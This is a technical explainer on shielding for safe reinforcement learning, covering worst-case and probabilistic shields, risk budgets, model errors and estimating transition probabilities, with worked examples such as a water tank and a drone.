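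- In round one, the valve loses if it still has to stay open at level 98 or 99, because the next step could overflow the tank. It also loses if it still has to stay closed at level 1. With one or two steps owed, that makes six losing states.
- In round two, an open valve that owes two steps loses at level 96 or 97, since one step could take it to 98 or 99 with another step still owed. A closed valve that owes two steps loses at level 2 for the same reason. That adds three states.
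- Round three adds nothing. Wherever the valve is free to switch, either staying or switching is safe.

Only nine of the 594 states are losing, but they determine what the shield does in many others. Opening the valve commits it to staying open for three steps, which could add 6 litres. Starting from level 93, the tank reaches 99 at most, but from level 94 it could reach 100, so the shield blocks opening above 93. Closing the valve commits it to staying closed for three steps, which could remove 3 litres. Starting from level 4, at least 1 litre remains, but from level 3 the tank could run dry, so the shield blocks closing below 4.

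Keeping the current setting commits the valve to only one more step, so the limits for that are looser:

| Valve, when free to switch | May stay as it is | May switch |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | At level 2 or above | At level 93 or below |
| Open | At level 97 or below | At level 4 or above |

If a closed valve is free to switch at level 1, the shield forces it open and keeps it open until the level reaches 4.

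If the pump is stronger and the maximum inflow is 3 litres per second, three open steps could add 9 litres, so the limit for opening drops from 93 to 90. The limit for closing stays at 4 because the inflow doesn't matter while the valve is closed. For a maximum inflow of *m*, the limit for opening is 99 − 3*m*. This limit is 3 at *m* = 32 and 0 at *m* = 33, at which point opening is never safe.

Without any bound on the inflow, opening the valve is never safe, and keeping it closed also fails because the outflow can drain the tank. When the valve is free and closed at level 1, no action is safe. In the next round level 2 becomes losing, then level 3, and so on until no winning state is left, so no shield can enforce the same formula as before. Könighofer and colleagues say that the practical solution in such a case is to lower the safety requirement, if possible.

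### Offering a list or correcting the choice

The shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions at every step, and the agent picks one. In post-shielding, the agent picks any action, and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe. Both versions allow the same actions and so give the same safety guarantee, but they differ in what the agent learns.

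Pre-shielding is equivalent to learning in an environment without the unsafe actions. The agent never tries them, so it never has to record their results. However, the learning algorithm must handle a set of allowed actions that changes from state to state, and must use that set in its updates. Q-learning, for example, estimates the expected reward of each action in each state, and updates the estimate for the last action using the best estimate in the next state. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) takes that best estimate over the safe actions only. Otherwise the agent could value a state because of an action it can never take there.

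Post-shielding works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns. But when the shield replaces an action during learning, it is unclear how the agent should update. Suppose the agent proposes opening the valve at level 95 and the shield keeps it closed. The agent can credit the reward that follows to "keep closed". Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways to treat the rejected proposal, "open". The agent can record a punishment for it, and so learn to avoid opening at 95 without the tank ever overflowing. Or it can record the reward it actually received, in which case it learns to value "open" at level 95 the same as "keep closed" and may go on proposing it forever.

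Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training. Punishing unsafe proposals does not guarantee that the final policy avoids them, and if they earn the normal reward, an optimal policy can include them. A pre-shield has to stay too, because the agent has learned nothing about actions that were never on its list.

The agent can also submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. If all *k* ranked actions are unsafe, the shield picks a different action, and the agent can make *k* + 1 updates from a single step.

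Learning algorithms that converge in ordinary MDPs still converge with a shield, since the shield and the environment together form another MDP. This holds under two conditions. First, the agent must be able to see the shield's state, such as how many more steps the valve must hold its current position, unless the environment's state already determines it. Second, the probabilities with which the shield chooses replacement actions must not change over time. The algorithm then converges to the best policy the shield allows, which may earn less reward than the best policy without a shield. Shields that learn from data break the second condition each time they are updated. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, some shield updates made the agent perform worse for a while, because it was in effect facing a new environment.

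The evidence on how to treat a rejected action is mixed. Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the executed action, because post-shielding otherwise obscures the link between actions and rewards. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the agents that received punishments settled on a suboptimal path. By contrast, Krasowski and colleagues found that punishing a simulated quadrotor's agent whenever the safety mechanism stepped in gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, across five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. Learning from the replacement action made results worse when the mechanism replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones. Their quadrotor has continuous states and a precomputed safe set instead of a temporal-logic game, so the result may not carry over to the tank. Since the choice affects reward and learning speed but not safety,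 a designer can try both.

### What the experiments found

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five tasks in their 2017 paper, and the 2018 conference version added a maze in the style of Pacman:

| Task | Safety rule | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid | Don't crash; don't stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | 2 seconds | No negative rewards, and faster learning |
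| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Don't crash into walls or the opponent | 0.6 seconds | Best path found only with a ranking of three actions and no punishment |
| Car driving round a block | Don't hit a wall | 2 seconds | No crashes, and faster learning |
| Atari game Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out; don't surface early without divers | Not stated | No violations, and unchanged performance |
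| Water tank | The level limits and valve rules above | Under 1 second | Same optimal policy, reached much sooner |
| Pacman-like 5 × 18 maze | Don't collide with the ghost | Under 7 seconds | Maze cleared from the first episode |

The car moves 3 pixels per step and can turn by at most 7.5 degrees. Its shield receives only information about which sides have a wall less than 60 pixels away, yet this was enough to prevent every crash. Without the shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. In the 9 × 9 grid, Alshiekh and colleagues also tried replacing the shield with a large penalty for unsafe actions. The agent still broke the rules while it learned, and it never reached the maximum reward that the other agents did.

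These experiments are good evidence that a shield need not slow learning down, but they provide little evidence about whether shields work when the model is inexact or the sensors are unreliable. In both grid worlds, the abstraction was an exact model. In Seaquest, the agent learned from screen images, while the shield read its inputs, such as the oxygen level and the submarine's depth, directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need reliable sensors for these measurements.

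How much a shield helps also depends on how hard the danger is to avoid. The unshielded drone in Könighofer and colleagues' experiment eventually learned to avoid the other drone. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) put an agent in a grid world with a patrolling adversary and averaged the results over five runs. The shield blocked any action that could lead to capture if the adversary made the worst possible moves. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal, but the unshielded one never learned to avoid the adversary effectively and kept being captured throughout training.

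### Why the shield is safe and blocks no more than it must

The proof that the shield keeps the specification satisfied is by induction. The game starts in the winning region, because otherwise no shield could be computed. From any winning state, whatever the environment does next, at least one action leads to another winning state. The shield therefore always has a safe action available, and because it executes only safe actions, the game never leaves the winning region.

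In a winning state, the safety automaton can be in its error state only if the abstraction has already entered its own error state. A correct abstraction never enters its error state, so the agent never violates the specification.

This argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so the guarantee holds from the first step, even if the agent is an untrained neural network, is badly programmed or tries to overflow the tank.

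A shield can ensure safety by blocking more actions than necessary. For example, a shield that allowed opening the valve only below level 10 would keep the tank safe but take away most of the agent's freedom. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore also prove minimal interference, meaning that their shield blocks an action only if it would be dangerous in some environment that the abstraction permits and that fits everything observed so far.

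The proof constructs such an environment from the abstraction by making every next state that the abstraction permits after an action equally likely. Any finite sequence of events that the abstraction allows then has a positive probability. The shield blocks an action only if the environment could afterwards force a violation using events the abstraction allows. Any violation of a safety specification occurs within finitely many steps, so this violation has a positive probability in the constructed environment, whatever the agent does later.

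In the constructed environment, an open valve adds 0, 1 or 2 litres to the tank per step with equal probability. If the agent opens the valve at level 94, three steps of 2 litres each overflow the tank, which happens with probability 1/27. A shield that let the agent open the valve at that level would not be safe in this environment.

In the real tank, somebody may always draw water while the valve is open, so that the level never rises by 2 litres three times in a row and opening at 94 would have been harmless. The shield still blocks it, because the overflow is possible in the abstraction. "Minimal" therefore means minimal for a given abstraction, and a designer who wants fewer blocked actions has to supply tighter bounds. The theorem also doesn't specify which safe action replaces a blocked one, and in the basic construction of the post-shield the choice is arbitrary.

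### When the bounds or the labels are wrong

An error in the abstraction can make the shield either too strict or unsafe. If the designer assumes a maximum inflow of 3 litres per second and the real maximum is 2, the shield unnecessarily blocks opening at levels 91 to 93. The agent loses some reward but stays safe. If the designer assumes 2 and the real maximum is 3, the shield allows opening at level 93, and the tank could reach 102.

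In the second case, the valve opens at 93 and the level rises to 96 in one step. The abstraction doesn't allow this, so it enters its error state. Alshiekh and colleagues call the resulting game state a "paradise state" and count it as won by the agent. If impossible behaviour counted as a loss for the agent, the environment could win from any state by doing something impossible, so the agent's winning region would be empty and the method would be useless.

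Once the game enters the paradise state, the guarantee lapses completely. Every action there leads back to the same state and counts as winning, so a shield that follows the game exactly never blocks anything again. For situations the game does not cover, Könighofer and colleagues suggest falling back on a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or on whichever action is least risky. This is sensible, but the correctness proof does not cover it. In the tank example, the fallback may also come too late. At level 96, the valve still has to stay open for two more steps, so closing it breaks the valve rule, while leaving it open may flood the tank.

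Wrong labels are harder to deal with because they may still be consistent with the abstraction. Suppose the level sensor reads 2 litres too low. At a true level of 95 litres it shows 93, and the shield allows the valve to open. Three steps later the tank has overflowed at 101 while the sensor shows 99, and the abstraction allowed every reading along the way. A sensor stuck at 50 would be no easier to catch, since the abstraction allows the level to stay the same at every step.

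Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a shield that can keep the agent out of states labelled "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. In Pranger and Könighofer's tool, the user writes a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model, and a mistake in that function has the same effect as a faulty sensor. For their own grid worlds, they avoid this problem by generating the model directly from the definition of the environment.

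### Noticing a wrong model and repairing it

The abstraction can also serve as a monitor. If it enters its error state, the real environment has done something the designer thought impossible, so the model is wrong. This warning is useful when it comes early. If the level rises by 3 litres in one step while the tank is half full, the operator can stop the agent, correct the bound and compute a new shield with the limit at 90. But if the first such rise happens at level 93, the alarm goes off after the dangerous action.

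A monitor also can't confirm that a model is right. A pipe that never delivered more than 2 litres per second in a month of recordings may still exceed that rate tomorrow. Krasowski and colleagues describe work by Fulton and Platzer that gives the agent several candidate models. Monitors check the candidates against past transitions, and the agent stays safe provided that at least one candidate is correct at all times. This is a weaker assumption than having a single correct model, but someone still has to come up with the correct candidate.

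Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, automate the repair. Their specifications use a fragment of LTL that separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees the agent must meet. When a checker detects a broken assumption, the system pauses the agent, weakens the assumption to fit what has just happened, and computes a new shield. If no strategy can meet the guarantees under the weaker assumption, the system weakens the guarantees as well.

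One of Georgescu and colleagues' test cases is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high and must stop after methane appears, because it could ignite the gas. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules contradict each other. One agent had a fixed shield that let its actions through unchanged in deadlocks. It met both rules in training, where the assumption held, but its success rate fell from 100% to zero when the researchers broke the assumption. The adaptive shield changed the rule so that the pump has to run only if there is no methane, and its success rate was 100%, averaged over ten seeds.

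However, they measured success against the repaired rules. The agent could not have kept all the original rules, so the adaptive shield gave one up. An engineer may well have done the same, but the repair restores a guarantee that is not necessarily the one the designer asked for.

The result is stronger in the second test case, Seaquest. The designer assumes that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the evaluation it falls twice as fast once it is below a threshold. Fixed shields built on the old assumption failed almost every time. The adaptive shield kept the rule that the submarine must never run out of oxygen, and gave up only some of the goals that require it to reach certain depths eventually. Unlike in the mine, a safe strategy still existed when the checker detected the change. In the tank at level 96 with two more open steps required, no repair of the assumptions could have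 kept both rules satisfied.

A designer who is unsure of a bound can also leave it as a parameter from the start. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds the shield as a wrapper around the environment. The shield adapts such parameters during the run, while the structure of the safety proof stays fixed.

### The method in practice

Computing a shield still takes a lot of computation, although the amount depends on the abstraction and not on the full environment. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods handle environments with billions of states, and removing features that don't affect safety, such as the temperature or delivery address for a drone, can shrink the model a great deal. But if the safety-relevant part is itself large, the game is large too. Partial observability increases the computation further, because the shield has to allow for every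 state the agent might be in. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the problem into smaller models that share information, so that a computer can work on them in parallel.

Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, object to both the computation and the effort of building a model. In their method, the user lists unsafe actions and the shield looks them up. This is easier to set up, but the user still needs to know the environment. To list "open above level 93", the user has to know the maximum inflow and do the calculation otherwise done by solving the game. The method allows the list to be incomplete and relies on the agent to generalise from it. The agent has no protection against an unlisted danger until it has learned about it, so safety is no longer guaranteed from the first action.

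Pranger and Könighofer write that shielding has a well-developed theory but few reinforcement-learning researchers use it, mainly because it takes expertise in formal methods and a lot of programming. Their Python library, Tempestpy, computes a shield from a model and a safety property and attaches it to a standard learning environment in a few lines of code. It supports pre- and post-shielding and can treat other actors in the environment as adversaries. It lists every state of the model explicitly, which limits it to small state spaces, and users have to write the model themselves for any environment other than Pranger and Könighofer's own grid worlds.

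Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also see the model as the weakness of existing shields, since most assume that the designer knows the safety-relevant behaviour of the environment, which is seldom the case in practice. A cautious abstraction requires less knowledge, because bounds are easier to obtain than probabilities. However, Könighofer and colleagues point out that a sensor or a motor can fail at any time, if only rarely. A model that ignores such failures is too optimistic, but one in which the environment can cause them at any time may leave the agent with no useful action. For these cases, they add probabilities to the model and let the shield accept a small risk.

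## Limiting risk when transition probabilities are known

Suppose a drone's motor has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step in the air, and a failure means a crash. A worst-case shield then classifies every state in the air as losing, so it never allows a drone on its pad to take off and leaves a drone already in the air with no permitted action.

Worst-case shields can also be too restrictive when safe actions exist. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a slippery corridor with a pit. An agent trained only for reward fell into the pit with probability 12.5%. The shield reduced this to zero but allowed only 2% of the agent's choices. A designer has to know the transition probabilities to allow more choices at a small risk of falling.

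### The smallest achievable risk

Let *x* be a state of the product model, which pairs a state of the environment with a state of the safety automaton. Let β(*x*) be the probability of ever reaching an error state from *x* if the agent acts as safely as possible. For an error state, β(*x*) = 1. For any other state,

β(*x*) = min over actions *a* of Σ P(*x*, *a*, *x′*) β(*x′*),

where the sum runs over the possible next states *x′*. The risk of an action is thus the average risk of its next states, weighted by their probabilities, and the safest agent picks the action with the lowest average. Suppose a drone hits a building with probability 5% if it flies north and 2% if it flies east, and that β is 1% in the cell it otherwise reaches. Flying north has a risk of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.95%, and flying east has a risk of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.98%, so β is 2.98%.

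The equation can have more than one solution. For example, if a parked drone can wait forever, waiting returns it to the same state with probability one, so the equation only requires that β equal itself. The true risk in this case is zero. In general, β is the smallest solution.

The usual way to compute β is value iteration. A program starts with 1 for error states and 0 for all others, and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. After *k* rounds, each state's value is the smallest achievable risk of a violation within *k* steps, written β*ₖ*. As *k* grows, β*ₖ* rises towards β but may remain far below it for a long time. Suppose a machine's only action is to keep running, and it breaks down with probability 0.1% per step. It is certain to break down eventually, so β = 1. But a program that stops once the values change by less than 0.001 stops after two rounds and returns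 about 0.2%.

To guarantee a limit on the total risk, a shield needs an upper bound on β. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) uses interval iteration to get one, which computes a second set of values from above and stops when the two sets are close.

### Blocking actions above a threshold

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use the recursion to decide which actions to block. The risk of an action over the next *k* steps is

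risk(*x*, *a*) = Σ P(*x*, *a*, *x′*) β*ₖ*₋₁(*x′*).

The simplest rule blocks any action whose risk is above an absolute threshold λ. In some states this blocks every action, so Pranger and Könighofer let the agent take the least risky one there. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also allows actions whose risk is within a fixed margin of the lowest.

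Jansen and colleagues mainly use a relative threshold δ between 0 and 1. Their shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no more than the risk of the safest action. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The shield always allows at least one action, but if the safest action has a risk of 40%, this δ also allows one with a risk of 80%. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every risky action unless δ is zero. This made the relative shield as strict as a worst-case shield in all four environments that Heck and colleagues tested.

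Jansen and colleagues look only ten steps ahead. Over an unlimited horizon, the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does, and errors in the model add up. A short horizon also reduces computation. However, an action can look safe for ten steps and still lead to a state where a violation can no longer be avoided.

Their main test was Pac-Man, where the agent must collect dots in a maze without being caught by a ghost. They estimated the ghosts' transition probabilities by watching them in small mazes and counting how often each took a given turn, depending on roughly where Pac-Man was. The safety model leaves out the dots, which reduces it from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹² for one of the mazes. Even that is too large to analyse at once, so the program examines the surroundings of each state separately and treats each ghost on its own.

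The results cover 300 training episodes per maze:

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Average score without / with shield | Win rate without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | −360 / 535 | 4% / 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | −196 / 254 | 4% / 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 61 minutes | −221 / −41 | 1% / 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | −129 / 340 | 0% / 0% |

An episode ends only when Pac-Man clears the maze or a ghost catches it, so a ghost still caught the shielded agent in 16% of episodes in the smallest maze. In the largest maze, a ghost caught it in nearly every episode. The agent scored better because it survived longer and collected more dots.

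Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead is not enough to avoid being surrounded. Treating the ghosts separately may also contribute. The program assumes the best escape from each ghost, but that escape may lead straight to another ghost, making the combined risk higher than calculated.

In the second test, a forklift robot collected packages in a warehouse shared with other robots. Without a shield, it delivered everything in 16% of episodes. A shield at the two crossings nearest the exit raised this to 31%, and one at eight crossings raised it to 71%. The remaining episodes ended in collisions.

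These experiments showed that a shield can greatly improve learning in models far too large for exact analysis. They provide less evidence about any particular threshold, because the shields loosened whenever the agent stopped making progress.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026) ran a cleaner test in MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds. Their agent had to reach a goal by crossing slippery tiles near lava. On each tile it slipped with probability 0.1, either north or south depending on the tilt. They trained shielded agents with absolute thresholds of 1% and 0.1% on the risk of ever reaching the lava, and others without a shield, with five runs for each. With either threshold, the shielded agents earned high rewards early but still fell into the lava a few times. The unshielded agents eventually earned reasonable rewards too, but kept falling in throughout training.

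Pranger and Könighofer generated the model from the definition of the environment, so its probabilities should match the real ones, and the few falls probably result from the risk that the thresholds permit. A shield with a positive threshold reduces violations, but a designer who needs no violations has to set the threshold to zero and find an environment where the shield still allows the agent to act.

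### Computing the shield during operation

Analysing every state in advance takes hours and produces a large table, most of which the agent may never use. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) proposed computing the shield while the agent is running. A robot driving down a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the next junction, so a program can use that time to build a small model of the situations the robot may face there, including the possible movements of other robots, and calculate the risk of each turn.

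If another robot commits to a direction before the first one arrives, the program can repeat the calculation with less uncertainty, and a turn that looked risky may now be safe.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on two-player Snake, where each snake must avoid hitting itself or the other. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but the time grows exponentially with the horizon and averaged more than ten seconds for horizons near 30. With a 15-step horizon, a simple learner never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still on, while a learner that had never had a shield won 54.

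The calculation has no guaranteed maximum time, so the agent needs a safe way to wait if it reaches a junction before the calculation finishes. The method therefore suits a warehouse robot better than a drone in gusty wind. It is also of little use if the agent has to decide at every step, because there is almost no time between decisions and the number of possible futures grows too fast.

Könighofer and colleagues also tested networks without the shield after training. On another map, a neural network trained without a shield won 870 of 1,000 unshielded games, while one trained with a shield won only 698. Penalising the network for blocked actions, which had worked well for Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor, raised its wins only to between 741 and 776, depending on the threshold. All the networks won more than 900 games when shielded. An agent trained with a shield can therefore be more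 dangerous without it than an agent that learned from its own collisions.

### Why a limit on each action does not limit the total

All these shields calculate an action's risk by assuming that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but they don't require it to. Jansen and colleagues warn that a series of bad choices, each of which the shield allows, can make a violation very likely.

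Suppose a drone passes 100 places where it can take a shortcut between two buildings. Each shortcut has a 1% risk of a crash, and the long way round has none. The calculated risk of each shortcut is 1%, because the calculation assumes that the drone will go the long way round from then on. A shield with a 1% threshold therefore allows all 100 shortcuts. If the drone takes them all, it crashes with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

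A stricter threshold is a poor remedy. If every step carries the same risk, keeping the total below 1% would require a threshold of about 0.01% per step. That would block every shortcut, even though the drone could take one and stay within that limit.

In a three-step example from Heck and colleagues, the last step has an unavoidable 10% risk. At each of the first two, the agent can choose between a safe action and one with a 10% risk. If the total risk must not exceed 20%, the agent can take one of the risky actions, for a total of 1 − 0.9² = 19%, but not both, which would bring the total to 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. A shield with a 20% threshold on each action allows both, since each has a calculated risk of 19% when the agent takes it. To stay within the limit without always forbidding the second risky action, the shield has to record whether the agent took the first.

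In Heck and colleagues' power management environment, the limit on total risk was 1%, but an agent trained only for reward violated the specification with probability 47.9%. A shield that limited how much each action could add to the smallest achievable risk never intervened, so this probability did not change.

A supervisor can't enforce a limit on total risk just by adding up the risks an agent has taken during a run and stopping it when it reaches the limit, because a run shows only one of the paths that chance could have taken. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe button and a deadly one, and the limit on total risk is 50%. An agent that would press the deadly button in only one of the rooms dies with probability 50%, which is within the limit. An agent that would press it whichever room it enters is certain to die. A supervisor who sees the agent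 reach for the deadly button in the left room can't tell whether the agent is within the limit, because that depends on what it would have done in the right room.

Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for any risk limit strictly between zero and one, there are environments where no shield can both enforce the limit and allow every acceptable policy. With a limit of zero, as in Alshiekh and colleagues' work, a shield can do both.

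One solution is to decide before each episode which choices to allow. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then add choices seen in earlier runs. They accept an addition only if the riskiest policy the shield would then permit stays within the risk limit. In the slippery corridor with a 10% limit, this let the agent make 20% of its choices, compared with 2% under the worst-case shield. The shield can allow more choices as the agent learns, but only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, it could allow the deadly button in whichever room the agent had entered, which would amount to allowing it in both.

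### Carrying a violation budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues let the agent decide how to use the permitted risk. They add a number *b*, called the safety level, to the state. It is the highest probability of a violation still allowed from the agent's current state. At the start of an episode, *b* equals the risk threshold for the whole episode.

When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses a budget *b′*(*x′*) for every state *x′* that might come next. The budgets must satisfy two conditions:

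Σ P(*x*, *a*, *x′*) *b′*(*x′*) ≤ *b*, and *b′*(*x′*) ≥ β(*x′*) for every possible next state.

The first condition keeps the average of the new budgets from exceeding the old budget. The second condition prevents the agent from setting a budget below the lowest risk it can achieve. β is 1 in an error state, so an action that leads there with probability 1% immediately uses up one percentage point of the budget.

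Suppose the budget is 5% and an action leads to state A with probability 0.9 and to state B with probability 0.1. The agent can assign 2% to A and 32% to B, because

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 1.8% + 3.2% = 5%.

This works if β is at most 2% in A and at most 32% in B. If the agent then arrives in B, it has a risk budget of 32% there and may act more boldly than it could have before. The risk over the whole episode still stays within 5%, because B was unlikely and the budget in A was reduced to compensate.

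If β were 40% in B, that state would use at least 4 of the 5 percentage points, and the risk allowed from A would be only about 1.1%. If β were also 2% in A, the action would need 5.8% in total, so the agent could not take it every time. But if another action needs only 3%, the agent can choose randomly between the two, taking the riskier one with a probability of up to 71%, which keeps the average at or below 5%.

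The budget also fixes the problem with the shortcuts. If the budget starts at 5% and each shortcut carries a 1% risk, the budget *b′* after the first safe passage must satisfy 0.01 + 0.99*b′* ≤ 0.05, so *b′* can be at most about 4.04%. After five shortcuts, about 0.1% is left, and the shield blocks the sixth. The total risk of the five is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%.

In the coin-toss example, the agent must assign its budgets before the coin lands. It can assign 100% to one room and nothing to the other, or 50% to each, but not 100% to both. The agent therefore supplies the information that the supervisor lacked.

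We can prove that the total stays within the budget by induction on the number of steps. In an error state the budget is 1, and in any other state the risk within zero steps is zero. Suppose the risk within *n* steps is at most the budget in every state. The risk within *n* + 1 steps is the average of the next states' risks within *n* steps. This is at most the average of their budgets, which is at most *b*. This holds for every *n*, so *b* also limits the risk of ever violating the specification.

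The agent also never runs out of permitted actions, because the safest action is permitted as long as the budget is at least β. The same holds when a program uses an upper bound in place of β, provided that applying the recursion to the bound never increases it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require the bounds they compute to meet this condition.

From the first episode on, the probability of a violation in each episode is at most the chosen threshold, as long as β at the starting state is no higher than that threshold. As with a worst-case shield, this bound doesn't depend on the agent's skill. A network that assigns its budgets badly will waste them but can't exceed them. The budget resets with every episode, so the risk still adds up over training.

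Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if the program uses the exact value of β, the best policy with a budget earns as much reward as the best of all policies that respect the threshold. If the program has only an upper bound on β, the reward approaches this optimum as the bound gets tighter, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the threshold.

The tests covered six environments, with thresholds between 0.1% and 5% per episode. The largest was a version of Pac-Man with one ghost and a safety model of more than 100,000 states. The agents stayed within the threshold throughout training and reached nearly the maximum reward in the four grid worlds with a fixed goal reward. Two standard methods for constrained learning seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned good rewards in every environment.

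The drawback is a larger learning problem, because the agent has to learn how to divide its budget as well as how to act. The shielded agent learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent in most environments, and much more slowly in two where it had to cross a bridge over lava or go around it. In those two, the unshielded agent quickly learned to take the short, dangerous route straight ahead.

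### What the designer has to know

The guarantee requires the designer to know the exact probability of every transition that affects safety, but not the rewards or anything else irrelevant to safety. A worst-case shield requires much less information because it needs only bounds. RECREG also requires less because it can run without a model, but it then guarantees safety only at convergence.

Errors in the probabilities carry through to the total risk. A 5% budget permits five shortcuts if each is assumed to have a 1% crash risk, but if the real risk is 2% each, the total is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls the need for a fully specified model a strong assumption, and replaces the exact probabilities with intervals estimated from data. Collecting the data has its own risks, because measuring how often a drone crashes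 in the shortcut requires flying it through many times. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur while gathering the information needed to compute β, unless a safe policy is already available.

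## Estimating transition probabilities without losing the guarantee

A designer often knows an environment's transition graph but not its probabilities, and some guarantees need only the graph. For example, a map shows that a drone flying north from cell 4A ends up in 4B or hits the building at 5B, but not how often the wind blows.

### What the graph alone can guarantee

If the agent must never violate the specification, the transition probabilities don't matter. A program can treat the graph as an abstraction in which the environment picks any of the listed next states, find the winning region as it did for the water tank, and delete every action that can lead out of that region. As long as the graph lists every next state that can occur, an agent restricted to the remaining actions satisfies the specification on every run, starting with its first action.

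Deleting the losing actions doesn't rule out any policy that is certain to be safe, because in a finite model every possible violation has a positive probability. The designer can therefore delete these actions first and then run any learning algorithm on what is left. Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018) point out in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* that for safety these two stages can be completely separate.

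### Requirements that no single action breaks

The two stages fail for "visit the charger infinitely often", or G F charger in LTL. Suppose a robot earns one unit of reward for every step it spends in a workshop, and a round trip to the charger takes two steps and earns nothing. The robot can reach the charger from everywhere, so the first stage deletes nothing. In the second stage, the robot learns that it earns the most reward by staying in the workshop, so it never charges. The designer could set a deadline of, say, one visit every ten steps, which is a safety specification. But this caps the average reward at 0.8 per step, while a robot that visits the charger less and less often could average 1 and still visit infinitely often.

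Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin study this problem for an agent that knows the graph and a positive lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. The agent learns the actual probabilities and the rewards while trying to maximise its long-run average reward. The requirement gives each state a number, and the smallest number that the agent sees infinitely often must be even. Software can translate any LTL formula into this form by adding an automaton to the model.

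In the charger example, the agent alternates between exploring at random and following the policy that looks best so far. Every stretch of exploration has at least a fixed positive chance of taking the robot to the charger, so the robot goes there infinitely often with probability one. Its average reward also reaches the best possible value with probability one.

A stricter designer may want the requirement to hold on every run, not just with probability one. For a safety specification in a finite model the two are equivalent, but here the first is stronger, because a robot that explores at random could miss the charger every time. To exclude this, the agent watches for long gaps between visits. If a gap exceeds a limit, the agent stops optimising and, for the rest of the run, follows a route that is certain to keep passing the charger. The designer can set the limits so that the probability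 of this switch is below any chosen positive value. Křetínský and colleagues prove that the probability can't always be zero, because in some environments no strategy that meets the requirement on every run is also certain to earn the best average reward.

The guarantee is weaker still if the agent must eventually commit to one part of its environment. Suppose a corridor joins two workshops, and the robot must eventually stop using it. The robot has to settle in one workshop after finitely many visits to each, and a finite sample can always mislead it. In such cases, the agent can come within any chosen margin of the best average reward, with any chosen probability below one. Křetínský and colleagues prove that it can neither eliminate the margin nor make success certain.

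Learning can also take a very long time, because the bound on the amount of exploration grows exponentially with the number of states. For example, if a robot must make 20 correct turns in a row to reach the end of a maze, and chooses randomly between two directions at each turn, it gets there about once in a million attempts.

Requiring the agent to visit the charger infinitely often doesn't ensure that it arrives before the battery is empty. That requires a deadline in the specification and a route in the graph that is certain to meet it.

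### From counts to intervals

The graph is no help when the agent can't avoid all risk, because it is the same for a drone whose motor fails once in a million steps and for one whose motor fails every other step. To keep the risk below a positive threshold, a shield needs transition probabilities, which have to be estimated if they are unknown.

The usual result is an interval model, an MDP in which each transition probability is known only to lie between two bounds. To build one, the agent or a simulator takes an action in a state many times. A program counts how often each next state follows and uses the counts to calculate lower and upper bounds that contain the true probability with a chosen confidence. A standard choice is the Clopper-Pearson interval. At 95% confidence, its upper bound is the probability at which a count at or below the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and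 its lower bound is the probability at which a count at or above the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time.

Suppose a drone has flown a shortcut *n* times without a crash. The calculation is the same as for clean episodes, but with 2.5% in place of 5%, so the upper bound is

*p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*),

which first falls below 1% at *n* = 368, compared with about 300 when the whole 5% is on one side.

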